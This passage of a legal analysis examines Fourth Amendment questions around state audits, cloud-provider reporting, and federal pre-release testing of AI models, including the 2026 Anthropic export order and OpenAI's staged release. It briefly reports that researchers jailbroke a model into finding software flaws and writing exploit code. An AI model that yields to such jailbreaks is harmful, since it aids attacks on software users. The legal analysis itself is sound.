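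The auditor then writes a report on whether the developer has substantially complied. The report must explain any material deviations, assess the company's internal controls in detail, and describe the kinds of information the auditor reviewed. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

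The developer may redact this report only for the same reasons as its other published documents, such as protecting trade secrets or security. It therefore can't remove a finding just because it is embarrassing or could lead to a penalty.

### Is the audit a state search?

A developer would first point out that the audit is mandatory, like the railroads' tests after major accidents, and that skipping it brings civil penalties. The state also decides what the auditor must examine and receives a version of the results. The auditor earns a fee, but Lu notes that a private party with an economic motive can still be a government agent. Hiring the auditor isn't ordinary consent either, since the law requires it.

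Illinois would answer that the developer keeps far more control than the railroad workers had. The developer chooses the auditor, sets the security rules and redacts the report before officials see it, and no official directs the audit. For decades, federal law has also required public companies to have their accounts audited, and courts don't appear to treat the accountants as government agents.

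The state could also distinguish *Skinner* because the government there made railroads search their employees, while Illinois makes a developer arrange an examination of itself. That looks more like a duty to check its own compliance and report the result. On this view, only the report that reaches the state matters, and the *Morton Salt* test governs it.

This is a good argument, but it doesn't fully answer *Skinner*. An outsider will read internal records that the developer would rather keep private, because Illinois requires it. A court could reasonably decide either way on whether the audit is a search. It might well assume that it is and go straight to whether the search is reasonable, where the state's case is stronger.

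The answer would be clearer if officials became involved in a particular audit. Suppose the attorney general's staff asked an auditor to look through the chief executive's emails for signs of a cover-up. The auditor would have no reason of its own to read them, so it would probably become a government agent for that search even if the rest of the audit was private.

### Would the audit be reasonable?

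The U.S. Supreme Court agreed with the railroad workers that the tests were searches but upheld them anyway. It did not require a warrant or any suspicion that a particular worker was impaired, because the government's safety interests outweighed the workers' privacy. A warrant would have added little, since the rules already specified who would be tested and when. The evidence would also have disappeared from the workers' blood in the time it took to get one.

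Illinois could use much of this reasoning. Every large developer faces the same audit once a year, so officials can't use it to harass one company. The state wants to prevent catastrophic accidents, and reading a company's records is much less intrusive than taking blood. However, an auditor's files won't disappear quickly, so Illinois can't claim the same urgency. *Skinner* also relied on the workers' reduced expectation of privacy in an industry long regulated for safety, and frontier AI has no such history.

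The developer could object that "reasonably necessary" is vague and that the law doesn't say who decides what it covers. Suppose an auditor asked for two years of messages between safety staff, and the developer offered only the formal approval records. The auditor has no power to fine the developer, but it could report that it lacked the evidence to confirm compliance. The attorney general could then sue, arguing that the developer had not obtained the required audit.

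A judge would hear the dispute before imposing a penalty, but in the Texas case Judge Higginson considered review at that stage too late. Illinois could remove much of the doubt by letting developers ask a judge or neutral official to settle such disputes during the audit. Even without that change, a facial challenge would probably fail, because most audits needn't involve a dispute over access.

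The developer would also have trouble relying on the cases that require a warrant to enter business premises, because the law gives the auditor access to materials but no right to enter the building. If the auditor comes to the developer's office, that may be because the developer insisted that the materials stay there.

A more promising objection is to how the state uses the results. The attorney general could use an audit report that lists deviations from the law as a draft complaint. In *Skinner*, the Court left open whether routine use of the test results in criminal prosecutions would suggest that the safety program was a pretext. Civil penalties for breaking the same safety law are weaker evidence of pretext, since regulators normally enforce their own rules. If prosecutors regularly used audits to build fraud cases against executives, the developer's argument would be considerably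 stronger.

### The 2024 proposal on cloud providers

Many developers rent computing power from cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, so a government could learn about training runs from those companies without asking the developer. On January 29, 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have used cloud companies this way. It was separate from the later proposal to make developers file quarterly reports.

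According to Lu, an American cloud company would have had to report when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with malicious cyber activity, such as attacks that overwhelm a website with traffic. The report would have included the customer's name, address, means and source of payment, email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses.

The proposal was based partly on an order from President Trump's first term and partly on the Biden order he later revoked, which contained the AI reporting duty. Commerce does not appear to have finalized the rule, so cloud companies have no duty to file these reports.

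The proposal still shows how a cloud company could become a government agent. Most of the listed facts were ordinary account information, such as a customer's address or payment method, which can't tell a company whether a model could help hackers. Lu concludes that the draft would not have made cloud companies government agents, because it required them to report training runs they knew about but not to look for others. That seems right, but if Commerce had penalized companies for failing to notice a dangerous model, they would have had to start looking.

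### Information in someone else's hands

Even if a cloud company acts for the government, its customer needs a protected interest in the information to have a Fourth Amendment claim. The third-party doctrine often defeats that claim. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a bank customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in checks and deposit slips voluntarily given to his bank. *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) applied the same reasoning to the phone numbers a person dials, which the phone company needs to connect the call.

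*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) limited the third-party doctrine. Police investigating a string of robberies had ordered wireless carriers to hand over records showing where a suspect's phone had been. The Court held that getting seven days of these records was a search. It reasoned that the records revealed far more about a person's life than bank slips did, and that people don't really choose to share their location with a carrier because they can hardly live without a phone. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Court called its decision narrow and kept the doctrine for other kinds of information.

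In *Chatrie*, the government argued that *Carpenter* covers only records that phones create automatically, whereas Google's users had chosen to turn on Location History, the feature that recorded their movements. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument because almost everything people do on a phone requires some such choice. The Court also said the data was "not truly shared", in the normal sense of wanting someone else to see or use it. Justice Kagan compared the data to emails, documents and photographs, which users reasonably regard as their own even when they are on Google's servers.

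That comparison helps a developer that rents servers, because the developer puts its training data and model weights there to use them, not to show them to the cloud company. But Kagan's remark about documents was an illustration, not a ruling on business files, and both decisions depended heavily on what phones reveal about private life. The government would point out that a developer negotiates its own cloud contract and could buy its own computers.

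The third-party doctrine could also matter to an Illinois audit. In *Couch v. United States* (1973), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a taxpayer couldn't reasonably expect privacy in business records she had given her accountant, because she knew that much of the information had to go into her tax return. If Illinois subpoenaed an auditor's notes and working papers, which the law exempts from public-records requests, the state could cite *Couch*. The developer would answer that the law had compelled it to open its files. The developer would be safer still if it had forbidden the auditor to keep copies.

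### Usage figures and encrypted content

Lu divides the information a cloud company might report into records it already keeps to run its business, such as how much computing power a customer bought and when, and material customers store and process, including training data. Lu compares the business records to the dialed numbers in *Smith* and expects courts to leave them unprotected. Lu's constitutional objection is to forcing a cloud company to open the customers' material, which could make the company a government agent.

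Cloud companies monitor their systems for performance and security, but Lu found no public sign that they examine the models their customers train. If they started only because a new law required it, they would struggle to show that they had their own reason for looking. The government could point to their terms of use, which prohibit some malicious activity, but that argument would be harder to make if a company had never read training data to enforce those terms.

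Customers can also encrypt their data and keep the keys. Confidential computing services protect data even while a program is using it, by processing it in a part of the hardware that the cloud company can't read. Lu argues that these measures support a reasonable expectation of privacy, much as a lock on a briefcase does.

Orin Kerr, a leading Fourth Amendment scholar, argued in 2001 that encryption can't create a reasonable expectation of privacy, because it resembles writing in code or a foreign language, and the Constitution doesn't stop officials from translating what they read. Lu cites the reply that a modern encryption key, unlike an ordinary code, can't be guessed, so it keeps people out as a lock does. Kerr's argument is strongest when the government already lawfully holds the encrypted data, and it does less to justify making a cloud company hand that data over.

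*Chatrie*, decided after Lu's article, somewhat strengthens the second half of the argument. If people can expect privacy in documents that Google can read, it would be odd to deny that expectation to a customer that has prevented its cloud provider from reading anything. The first half also looks secure, because *Chatrie* did not overrule *Smith* or *Miller*. But very detailed usage records might fall between Lu's two groups. A log of every chip's activity could reveal something about how a developer trains its models that the total number of hours would not.

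Cloud companies could try to solve the problem by adding a contract term that lets them inspect training runs for the government. Courts disagree about whether a customer who accepts such a term gives up Fourth Amendment protection. Some have treated the terms as decisive, while the Sixth Circuit held that an email provider's right to access messages did not end its customers' expectation of privacy. Clear notice would strengthen the government's argument, especially against a developer whose lawyers had read the contract.

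Courts also disagree about automated checks. If software flagged a training run as suspicious and an official then opened files that no employee had read, the Ninth Circuit would probably treat opening them as a new search. The Fifth and Sixth Circuits have been more willing to treat the official as merely confirming what the software found.

### Whose claim is it?

Fourth Amendment rights are personal, so a company can't win by showing that the government searched someone else. A developer can object to an auditor reading its internal records. As a cloud customer, it can also object to the cloud company opening the data and weights the developer stores on rented servers.

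The cloud company has its own Fourth Amendment claim over its business records, as Airbnb did in New York. The third-party doctrine doesn't defeat that claim, because the company hasn't given those records to anyone. But *Shultz* probably defeats it when the government demands only a short report on who rented how much computing power, since the cloud company, like a bank, already has most of the facts. If the company had to write software to break its own encryption, its main objection would be that the government was compelling speech in violation of the First Amendment.

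The 2024 proposal targeted foreign customers, many of whom would have had no claim because foreigners outside the United States generally can't invoke the Fourth Amendment. The cloud companies would have had to bring any search challenge themselves. A similar rule for American developers would face challenges from both the developers and the cloud companies.

People who use a developer's chatbot may have a separate claim over their conversations. The Congressional Research Service found in May 2026, before *Chatrie*, that federal courts did not appear to have decided whether users can expect those conversations to stay private. *Chatrie* strengthens the users' claim because a private chatbot conversation closely resembles an email. If Illinois auditors began reading conversations to check how a developer handles misuse, the developer could object to the exposure of its own records but couldn't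 base a Fourth Amendment claim on its users' privacy rights.

A cloud company may comply with a government demand before the customer hears about it and can object. The Stored Communications Act, a federal law, limits what many cloud companies can disclose and requires officials to use a subpoena, court order or warrant, depending on the information, but it doesn't guarantee customers advance notice of every demand. A developer that rents servers can reduce this risk by keeping its own encryption keys and getting the cloud company to promise notice whenever the law allows it.

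## Do developers consent freely to federal testing before release?

Federal officials also test some AI models before public release, with the developers' agreement. A company that freely consents to a search can't later object that officials had no warrant. So if developers freely consent to testing, they have no Fourth Amendment claim, even if testing a model counts as a search.

Developers almost certainly consented freely to the agreements they signed before June 2026. That month the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two of its Claude models, and the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of a model. A developer that has agreed to testing since then has a better argument that it had no real choice. It would still find coercion hard to prove, and it has good reasons not to sue.

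### The testing agreements

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests AI models for risks to national security. It announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. On May 5, 2026, it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

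NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* outlines what developers provide. CAISI evaluates models before release and can keep studying them afterwards. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Developers often provide versions with weakened safeguards or none, which lets evaluators see what a model can do without those restrictions. Staff from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

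If a law compelled this access, the access would be more intrusive than anything the state laws require. But the announcement mentions no duty to sign and no penalty for leaving, and it describes the product improvements that follow from testing as voluntary. Developers may also benefit, because government specialists know things about weapons and foreign hackers that a company can't easily find out.

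### Executive Order 14409

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, so that the director of the National Security Agency could decide which ones are "covered frontier models". By the same deadline, the agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers.

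Under that framework, a developer could ask the government whether its model is covered, then give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", which the government would help choose. The public might wait longer, because the 30 days come before the first limited release. The order calls for protection of confidential information and intellectual property but doesn't specify what happens if the testers find something alarming.

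The order also has a disclaimer that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials have relied heavily on this disclaimer, but it limits only what that section authorizes. Elsewhere the order preserves the powers agencies have under other laws, and Commerce used one of those powers ten days later. The order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer couldn't sue officials merely for ignoring the disclaimer.

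Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) noted that the order imposes no formal obligations on developers but asked whether the government might use early access to impose "soft mandates".

### The unpublished framework

An official said on August 3 that the framework was finished, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House would not say what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Constantin (2026), *The White House says its AI framework is done*.

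The next day, representatives of more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, went to the White House to review the framework, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Officials told the companies that testing would not for now extend to open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The participants were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle details, so the framework may have been less finished than the official had suggested.

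Outsiders have learned little since. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act, and in September the government released 132 pages. These revealed the framework only "very partly", according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) pointed out that the public still didn't know which models the framework covers. In early November, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director refused to produce key documents despite an agreement reached in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The White House does not appear to have published the framework since.

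### Anthropic withdraws two models

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was meant for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

Anthropic had cooperated with the government beforehand. A source close to the company said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that it told officials about the release several times and they did not object. A source in Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models* said Anthropic had also completed pre-release testing and received approval.

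On Thursday, June 11, Amazon told officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. The researchers had gotten Fable to identify security flaws in software and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On Friday officials spent hours trying unsuccessfully to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down.

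The Commerce Department's order relied on export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred every foreign national from using either model, including those in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone.

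The two sides still disagree about whether the order was necessary. In his letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models (Kim, 2026, *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*). White House adviser David Sacks said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem or withdraw Fable. Other officials called the order a last resort (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). Anthropic objected that the letter gave no details of the threat. It later reported that all the other models it tested, including an older and much smaller Claude, could produce the same attack code.

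The government has not published the order or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely basis. That law lets Commerce privately notify a company by letter that it needs a license for activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction. Commerce has often sent these letters about chip sales to China, but an order this broad was unprecedented.

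Commerce let some American organizations use Mythos again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Anthropic restored access to Fable on July 1. According to the German broadcaster DW, Lutnick wrote that he had lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for future models, and report malicious activity. He added that Commerce could reimpose them if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) commits Anthropic to giving officials expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to providing staff and computing power for the tests.

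### OpenAI limits a release

While Anthropic's models were offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners that the government had approved. This was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

OpenAI agreed, and the limited release began on June 26, two weeks after the order against Anthropic. Quartz (2026) reported that 20 partners would get access and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees the government was approving access "customer by customer". OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* describes the limits as a response to a request. OpenAI said it didn't want such a process to become "the long-term default", but called it the strongest path to a wider release within weeks.

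CAISI then did more testing, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On July 7 a source told reporters that the administration had given OpenAI permission to go ahead. A White House official denied it, saying "No such permission is required or granted," according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). OpenAI released the model to the public two days later.

The order against Anthropic and the limits on GPT-5.6 were not searches, because restricting who can use a model doesn't by itself give officials information about it. They still matter under the Fourth Amendment because they may explain why a developer lets officials test its models.

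### Is this licensing in practice?

Many critics doubt that developers consent freely. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, makes the fullest case in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. It concedes that no single step amounts to licensing, and even that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But it argues that the administration now decides in secret what standards models must meet, who gets early access and when companies may release them, and that Anthropic's experience is an implicit threat to every other developer.

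Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the arrangement an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, said that a company can't really refuse once the White House decides that its model threatens national security.

The critics can also quote officials. During the Anthropic dispute, one told Axios that any model at or above Mythos's level would need to go through the administration. For 18 days, Anthropic also needed a license to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. When Lutnick withdrew the controls, he announced that "a license is no longer required," according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

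The government answers that nobody has to take part. The White House official who denied giving OpenAI permission said decisions about a release "rest entirely with the companies". Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) points out that Trump has not used the Defense Production Act to compel disclosure. Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to testing almost two years before the June order. Open-weight models are exempt for now, which would be a large gap if this were a licensing system. No developer is publicly known to have refused testing and suffered for it.

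The critics are probably right about the most capable closed models. A company that ignored a request like the one OpenAI received would be taking a serious risk. But a judge in a Fourth Amendment case would have to decide the narrower question of whether officials coerced a particular developer into giving particular access.

### What counts as consent

Early one morning, police in Sunnyvale, California, stopped a car with a burned-out headlight. An officer asked a passenger, whose brother owned the car, if he could search it. The passenger told him to go ahead and helped open the trunk. Police found stolen checks under a seat, and prosecutors used them against another passenger, Bustamonte.

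In *Schneckloth v. Bustamonte* (1973), the U.S. Supreme Court held that consent to a search must be voluntary and that courts should judge this from all the circumstances. Knowing that one may refuse is a sign of free consent, but the government doesn't have to prove that the person knew. Justice Stewart wrote that officials may not extract consent by "implied threat or covert force", so a developer need not show an open threat.

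The Court had already ruled in *Bumper v. North Carolina* (1968) that giving in to a claim of legal authority is not consent. Officers had told a suspect's grandmother that they had a warrant to search her house. She let them in, and they found a rifle. Prosecutors relied on her consent instead of the warrant. The Court rejected that argument because an officer who claims to have a warrant is in effect telling the resident that she has no right to resist.

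A valid statute can make consent unnecessary. In *United States v. Biswell* (1972), a federal agent asked to inspect a licensed gun dealer's locked storeroom and showed him the law that allowed it, and the dealer let him in. The Court upheld the search without asking whether the dealer had freely agreed, because the statute authorized the inspection. The government can't easily use this argument for pre-release testing, because no statute requires developers to submit to it and the President's order disclaims any such requirement. If testing is a search, officials must therefore show genuine consent or justify the search another way.

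### How official pressure affects consent

Most consent cases involve police officers, and the concern is often physical intimidation. A developer would also want a precedent about regulators who use their power to pressure a business. The best known is *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo ran the New York Department of Financial Services, the agency that now registers AI developers. The NRA alleged that she had offered the insurance market Lloyd's leniency for violations if it stopped insuring gun groups. The Supreme Court unanimously held that this conduct, if it occurred as alleged, violated the First Amendment.

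In such cases, courts look at an official's words and tone, whether the official has regulatory power over the listener, whether the official mentioned bad consequences, and whether the listener took the words as a threat. A developer could argue that a request for early access can be coercive even if officials call it voluntary.

But *Vullo* is a speech case. It bars officials from pressuring a company into punishing someone else's views, and it doesn't define consent to a search. A court could apply its reasoning to searches, since both kinds of case depend on whether official pressure left a real choice, but the court wouldn't have to. *Vullo* also allows officials to use persuasion.

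### A developer that has watched Anthropic

Suppose a developer finishes a model in January 2027 that is better at hacking than Mythos 5. Officials invite the developer to give CAISI 30 days' access to a version without safeguards, and they don't mention Anthropic. The developer's executives agree because they fear that a refusal would bring an export order.

The government would probably win the consent argument on those facts. The developer had lawyers and time to negotiate, unlike a motorist stopped by police at night. The invitation described the testing as voluntary, and the White House has publicly denied that companies need its permission. Officials claimed no right to the model, so *Bumper* doesn't fit well. Even if the developer described its fear, courts would be reluctant to call that coercion, because companies often cooperate with regulators to stay on good terms with them.

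A developer's best evidence that it didn't consent freely would be the events of June 12, when Anthropic declined officials' request to withdraw Fable voluntarily and received a compulsory order within hours. A reasonable executive could conclude that officials ask first and compel afterwards. However, officials made that request about a model already on sale, after a specific warning from Amazon, so it doesn't show what would happen to a company that refused testing of an unreleased model. Anthropic also received the order despite having cooperated before the launch, so a developer can't safely assume that agreeing to testing will prevent later government intervention.

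An email from an official telling the developer to remember what happened to Fable could change the result, because it would be evidence of the implied threat that *Schneckloth* forbids. But if the developer had signed a testing agreement in May 2026 and continued under it, the government could reply that the June order had changed nothing.

Anthropic's promises come closest to coerced consent. The company made them to the government while federal controls were keeping its newest products off the market, and Lutnick linked the end of those controls to the company's commitments. But Anthropic had let officials test its models for nearly two years before that. Even while protesting the order, it said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair process set out in a statute. The government would cite both facts as evidence that Anthropic was willing regardless of the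 pressure.

Whether the consent was voluntary would depend largely on whether the export order was lawful. When police threaten to get a warrant, lower courts usually accept the resulting consent if the police had grounds for the warrant, but are much more skeptical if the threat was baseless. If Commerce had the power to restrict Fable, it could probably offer to lift the restriction in return for reasonable security commitments. If the order went beyond the export statute, the commitments would look more like consent obtained through a baseless threat.

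Consent also covers only what the developer agreed to. A developer that lets CAISI question a model for 30 days hasn't agreed that officials may copy its weights or show them to another agency. If they did, the developer could object even if it had freely agreed to the tests, and it wouldn't have to prove that it was threatened into consenting. A developer should therefore put in writing what officials may do with a model and when they must stop.

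### Why a lawsuit is unlikely

No developer appears to have sued over pre-release testing. Protect Democracy's lawsuit was for documents.

Developers depend on the goodwill of the officials they would be suing. One person familiar with the June dispute told Axios, "Companies will not screw with the White House." OpenAI has a contract to provide AI on the military's classified systems. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, noted in July that Anthropic relied heavily on federal contracts and was planning to sell shares to the public. An open fight with the administration could disrupt both, as could the risk that officials would turn Anthropic's models off again.

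Developers can sue the government, as Anthropic has over a separate Pentagon decision to label it a supply-chain risk. But a few weeks of testing usually cost a developer much less than a lawsuit and a delayed launch would. A company with a model ready to sell has a particular reason to cooperate, because a competitor may overtake it during the lawsuit.

The framework's secrecy makes a suit harder to prepare. A developer can't easily argue that the framework is coercive if a judge can't read it, and the threshold for covered models is classified. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies that have seen the framework are mostly large ones with a lot to lose, and that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. Under *Patel*, uncertainty about the framework's terms would also count against a facial challenge. The government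 could also ask a court to exclude evidence about national security.

The developer would then have to show an injury that officials caused and a judge could remedy. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups had spent money to avoid government surveillance they feared. The U.S. Supreme Court held 5–4 that they couldn't create a right to sue by responding to a harm that was not certainly impending. The government would argue that a developer that opened its model to testers because it feared an export order is in the same position. The developer would have a fairly good reply, since the *Clapper* plaintiffs couldn't show that anyone had intercepted their calls, whereas CAISI would have examined the developer's model.

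Even a developer that overcame this obstacle might gain little. The testing would probably be over by the time a judge ruled, and to get an injunction against future pressure, the developer would have to show that officials were likely to pressure it again. The Supreme Court has also made it very hard to win damages from federal officials for constitutional violations, and when the NRA's case went back to a lower court, that court held that Vullo was immune from damages.

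A developer that challenged the export order instead could not rely on the usual rules for judicial review of federal agencies, because Congress has exempted decisions under the 2018 export law from them. A constitutional claim could probably still go ahead.

The best plaintiff would be a developer that lost the right to sell its model because it refused testing, and that had a message from an official linking the two. It would have a clear injury and strong evidence of pressure, but its Fourth Amendment claim would be awkward because officials would never have tested the model.

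## Would compulsory access to an unreleased model be a search?

CAISI tests unreleased models with the developers' consent. If Congress made that access compulsory, the government could no longer rely on consent to defend the testing. A court would have to decide whether testing a model is a search and, if so, whether the search is reasonable.

No court appears to have decided either question. The precedents concern magazines, stereos, chemical plants and blood samples, so most of what follows about AI models is inference. The answer probably depends on how much access officials get. There are four main levels:

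- Officials send prompts to a model that the company hosts.
- They use a version of the model without safety filters.
- They inspect the weights or training records on site.
- They take a copy of the weights.

Some forms of compulsory access might also be seizures. Under *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), the government seizes property when it meaningfully interferes with someone's possession of it.

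### Sending prompts

Once a company releases a model, officials can query it like any other customer. In *Maryland v. Macon* (1985), a detective bought two magazines from an adult bookstore. The U.S. Supreme Court held that this was neither a search nor a seizure, because he went where the public could go and paid for what he took.

Under the privacy test, a court would probably accept that a developer reasonably expects officials to stay out of an unreleased model, because the developer limits who can use it and makes outside testers promise confidentiality. The closest precedent is *Dow Chemical Co. v. United States* (1986). The Court recognized that a company can expect privacy inside its buildings, but held 5–4 that photographing Dow's plant from an airplane was not a search. It also said that trade secret law does not define the limits of the Fourth Amendment, so a developer can't win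 just by showing that a competitor who gained the same access would be liable.

The property test is less useful here, since nobody physically enters any property. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), the Court held that attaching a GPS tracker to a car was a search, but said that cases involving only electronic signals would still be decided under the privacy test.

The government could argue that officials testing a model are only asking questions, as they do when they require a report. But the model generates its responses only when officials prompt it, and the developer can't choose the wording, so the testing is more like a laboratory analysis than a request for records. In *Skinner*, the Court treated analyzing a worker's blood as an invasion of privacy separate from drawing it, although that analysis can reveal medical facts, which testing a model doesn't.

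The government could also rely on *Jacobsen*, but the argument is weak. In that case, federal agents tested white powder from a damaged parcel, and the Court held that the test was not a search because it could reveal only whether the powder was cocaine, which is illegal to possess. Officials might argue that a narrow test for knowledge of biological weapons likewise reveals only a danger. But it is legal to own a model that contains dangerous knowledge, and a few hours of prompting would also show testers how good the model is at ordinary work.

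Compulsory prompting is therefore probably a search, but a mild one if the developer plans to release the model within weeks. It is not a seizure, because the developer keeps the model and can still use it.

### A version without safety filters

CAISI now often tests versions with weakened safeguards. Customers never get these versions, so *Macon* would not help the government even after the ordinary version went on sale. The search would also be more intrusive, because officials would learn the worst the model can do and, by comparing the two versions, which safeguards prevent it. There is still no seizure if the developer hosts the version with weakened safeguards.

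Sometimes an unfiltered version of the model doesn't exist. A developer can switch off a separate program that screens prompts, but developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, and undoing that takes more training. A law that made a developer build an unfiltered model would compel it to do work as well as disclose information.

Apple faced a similar demand in 2016, when the FBI obtained an order requiring it to write software that would help unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. The FBI got into the phone another way and dropped the case before any appeals court ruled. Apple argued mainly that no statute authorized the order and that the order compelled speech. A developer would probably have to make the same arguments, because the Fourth Amendment limits how officials obtain information and has little bearing on whether they can force a company to work on its product.

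### Inspecting weights and training records on site

*See* and *Barlow's* already establish that entering the non-public parts of a developer's offices or data center without consent is a search under either test.

It is less obvious what the inspectors could learn, because nobody can tell what a model does by reading its weights. This probably doesn't defeat the developer's claim, since under *Chatrie* the Fourth Amendment applies whatever the quality of the information. Inspectors could also bring software to analyze the weights. Training records reveal more to a human reader. They show what data the company used, which experiments failed and how it fixed them, so a competitor might value them almost as much as the model.

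Looking at these things is not a seizure. In *Arizona v. Hicks* (1987), a police officer moved a stereo to read its serial numbers and wrote them down. The Court held that moving the stereo was a search but copying the numbers was not a seizure. Inspectors' note-taking would probably not be a seizure either. If inspectors made the developer stop a training run or lock its files while they worked, they would be interfering with its property, and the developer could argue that this was a seizure.

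### Taking a copy of the weights

Giving officials a copy of the model's weights is by far the most intrusive level of access, because they can run the model for years, remove its safeguards, or lose it to hackers.

Courts would very likely treat compelled copying of secret weights as a search. It is unsettled whether copying even ordinary computer files is also a seizure. The developer would still have its own copy, which under *Hicks* suggests that officials seized nothing. A federal judge in Seattle reasoned this way in *United States v. Gorshkov* (2001), after FBI agents downloaded files from a Russian hacker's computers without a warrant. But Orin Kerr has argued that copying computer files can be a seizure even when the owner keeps the originals.

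A developer has a better argument than the owner of the stereo did. A stereo is worth just as much after an officer writes down its serial number, but a secret model is valuable largely because nobody else has it. Judges who prefer the property approach might find this persuasive. Justice Gorsuch, then an appeals judge, wrote in *United States v. Ackerman* (2016) that opening someone's email looked like a trespass to property as well as an invasion of privacy. A court could reasonably hold that copying the weights takes away the developer's power to exclude others, and that this is enough interference to count.

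Losing the seizure argument would do little harm to the developer's Fourth Amendment case, because the government would still have to justify the search. The Takings Clause governs whether the government must also pay for a trade secret it takes.

### What would make the access reasonable

A warrant is the safest legal basis for compulsory access. A plan to test every new model above a computing threshold would probably be neutral enough to support one under *Barlow's*. The judge could limit how long the tests last and where the weights are kept. Companies plan major releases months ahead, so officials would usually have time to apply.

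A law could provide precompliance review instead of requiring warrants. Officials would need neither under the exception for closely regulated industries, though frontier AI probably doesn't qualify yet. The government would quote *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), a mining case in which the Court said it would be absurd if new and dangerous industries such as nuclear power could never qualify because they lacked a long history of regulation.

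Officials could also rely on the special needs doctrine, which allows searches without a warrant or suspicion if their purpose is something other than catching criminals, such as safety, and a warrant requirement would be impracticable. The railroad tests in *Skinner* qualified. In *Ferguson v. City of Charleston* (2001), a public hospital tested pregnant patients for cocaine and passed positive results to the police. The hospital hoped to get the women into treatment, but the Court held that the doctrine did not apply because the immediate purpose of the tests was to produce evidence for the police.

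Model testing could satisfy the purpose requirement if the testers worked for a safety agency and the law kept their results from prosecutors. The government would have more trouble explaining why it couldn't wait for a judge, because a model doesn't disappear the way alcohol in a worker's blood does. Officials might answer that the model could be stolen or misused by its developer in the meantime. That risk is a good reason to hold a quick hearing or order the model secured, but a less convincing reason to skip the hearing altogether.

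The level of access matters here too. Under *Skinner*, the government need not choose the least intrusive search, but courts still weigh the intrusion against the need. Officials who wanted the weights would have to explain what they could learn from having them that they couldn't learn by testing the model on the company's servers. They might have a decent explanation, because some tests rely on classified knowledge about weapons and the government may not want a company's computers to record the questions. A law could let officials run a sealed copy on a classified system and require them to delete it afterwards.

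### Testing before sale

The government's best argument is that compulsory testing is ordinary product regulation, like the premarket inspections that the Court did not question in *See*. Mark and Scher describe three federal systems that a law on AI models could copy. Aircraft makers need their designs certified, drug companies go through staged reviews, and reactor builders need separate permission to build and to operate. Drug companies must also disclose how they make the drug and supply samples on request, so a developer can't object merely because the information is secret.

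This argument works well for prompts and reasonably well for unfiltered versions. Regulators may worry most about models that only the company's own staff will use, but the argument is weaker for those because the developer isn't asking to sell anything.

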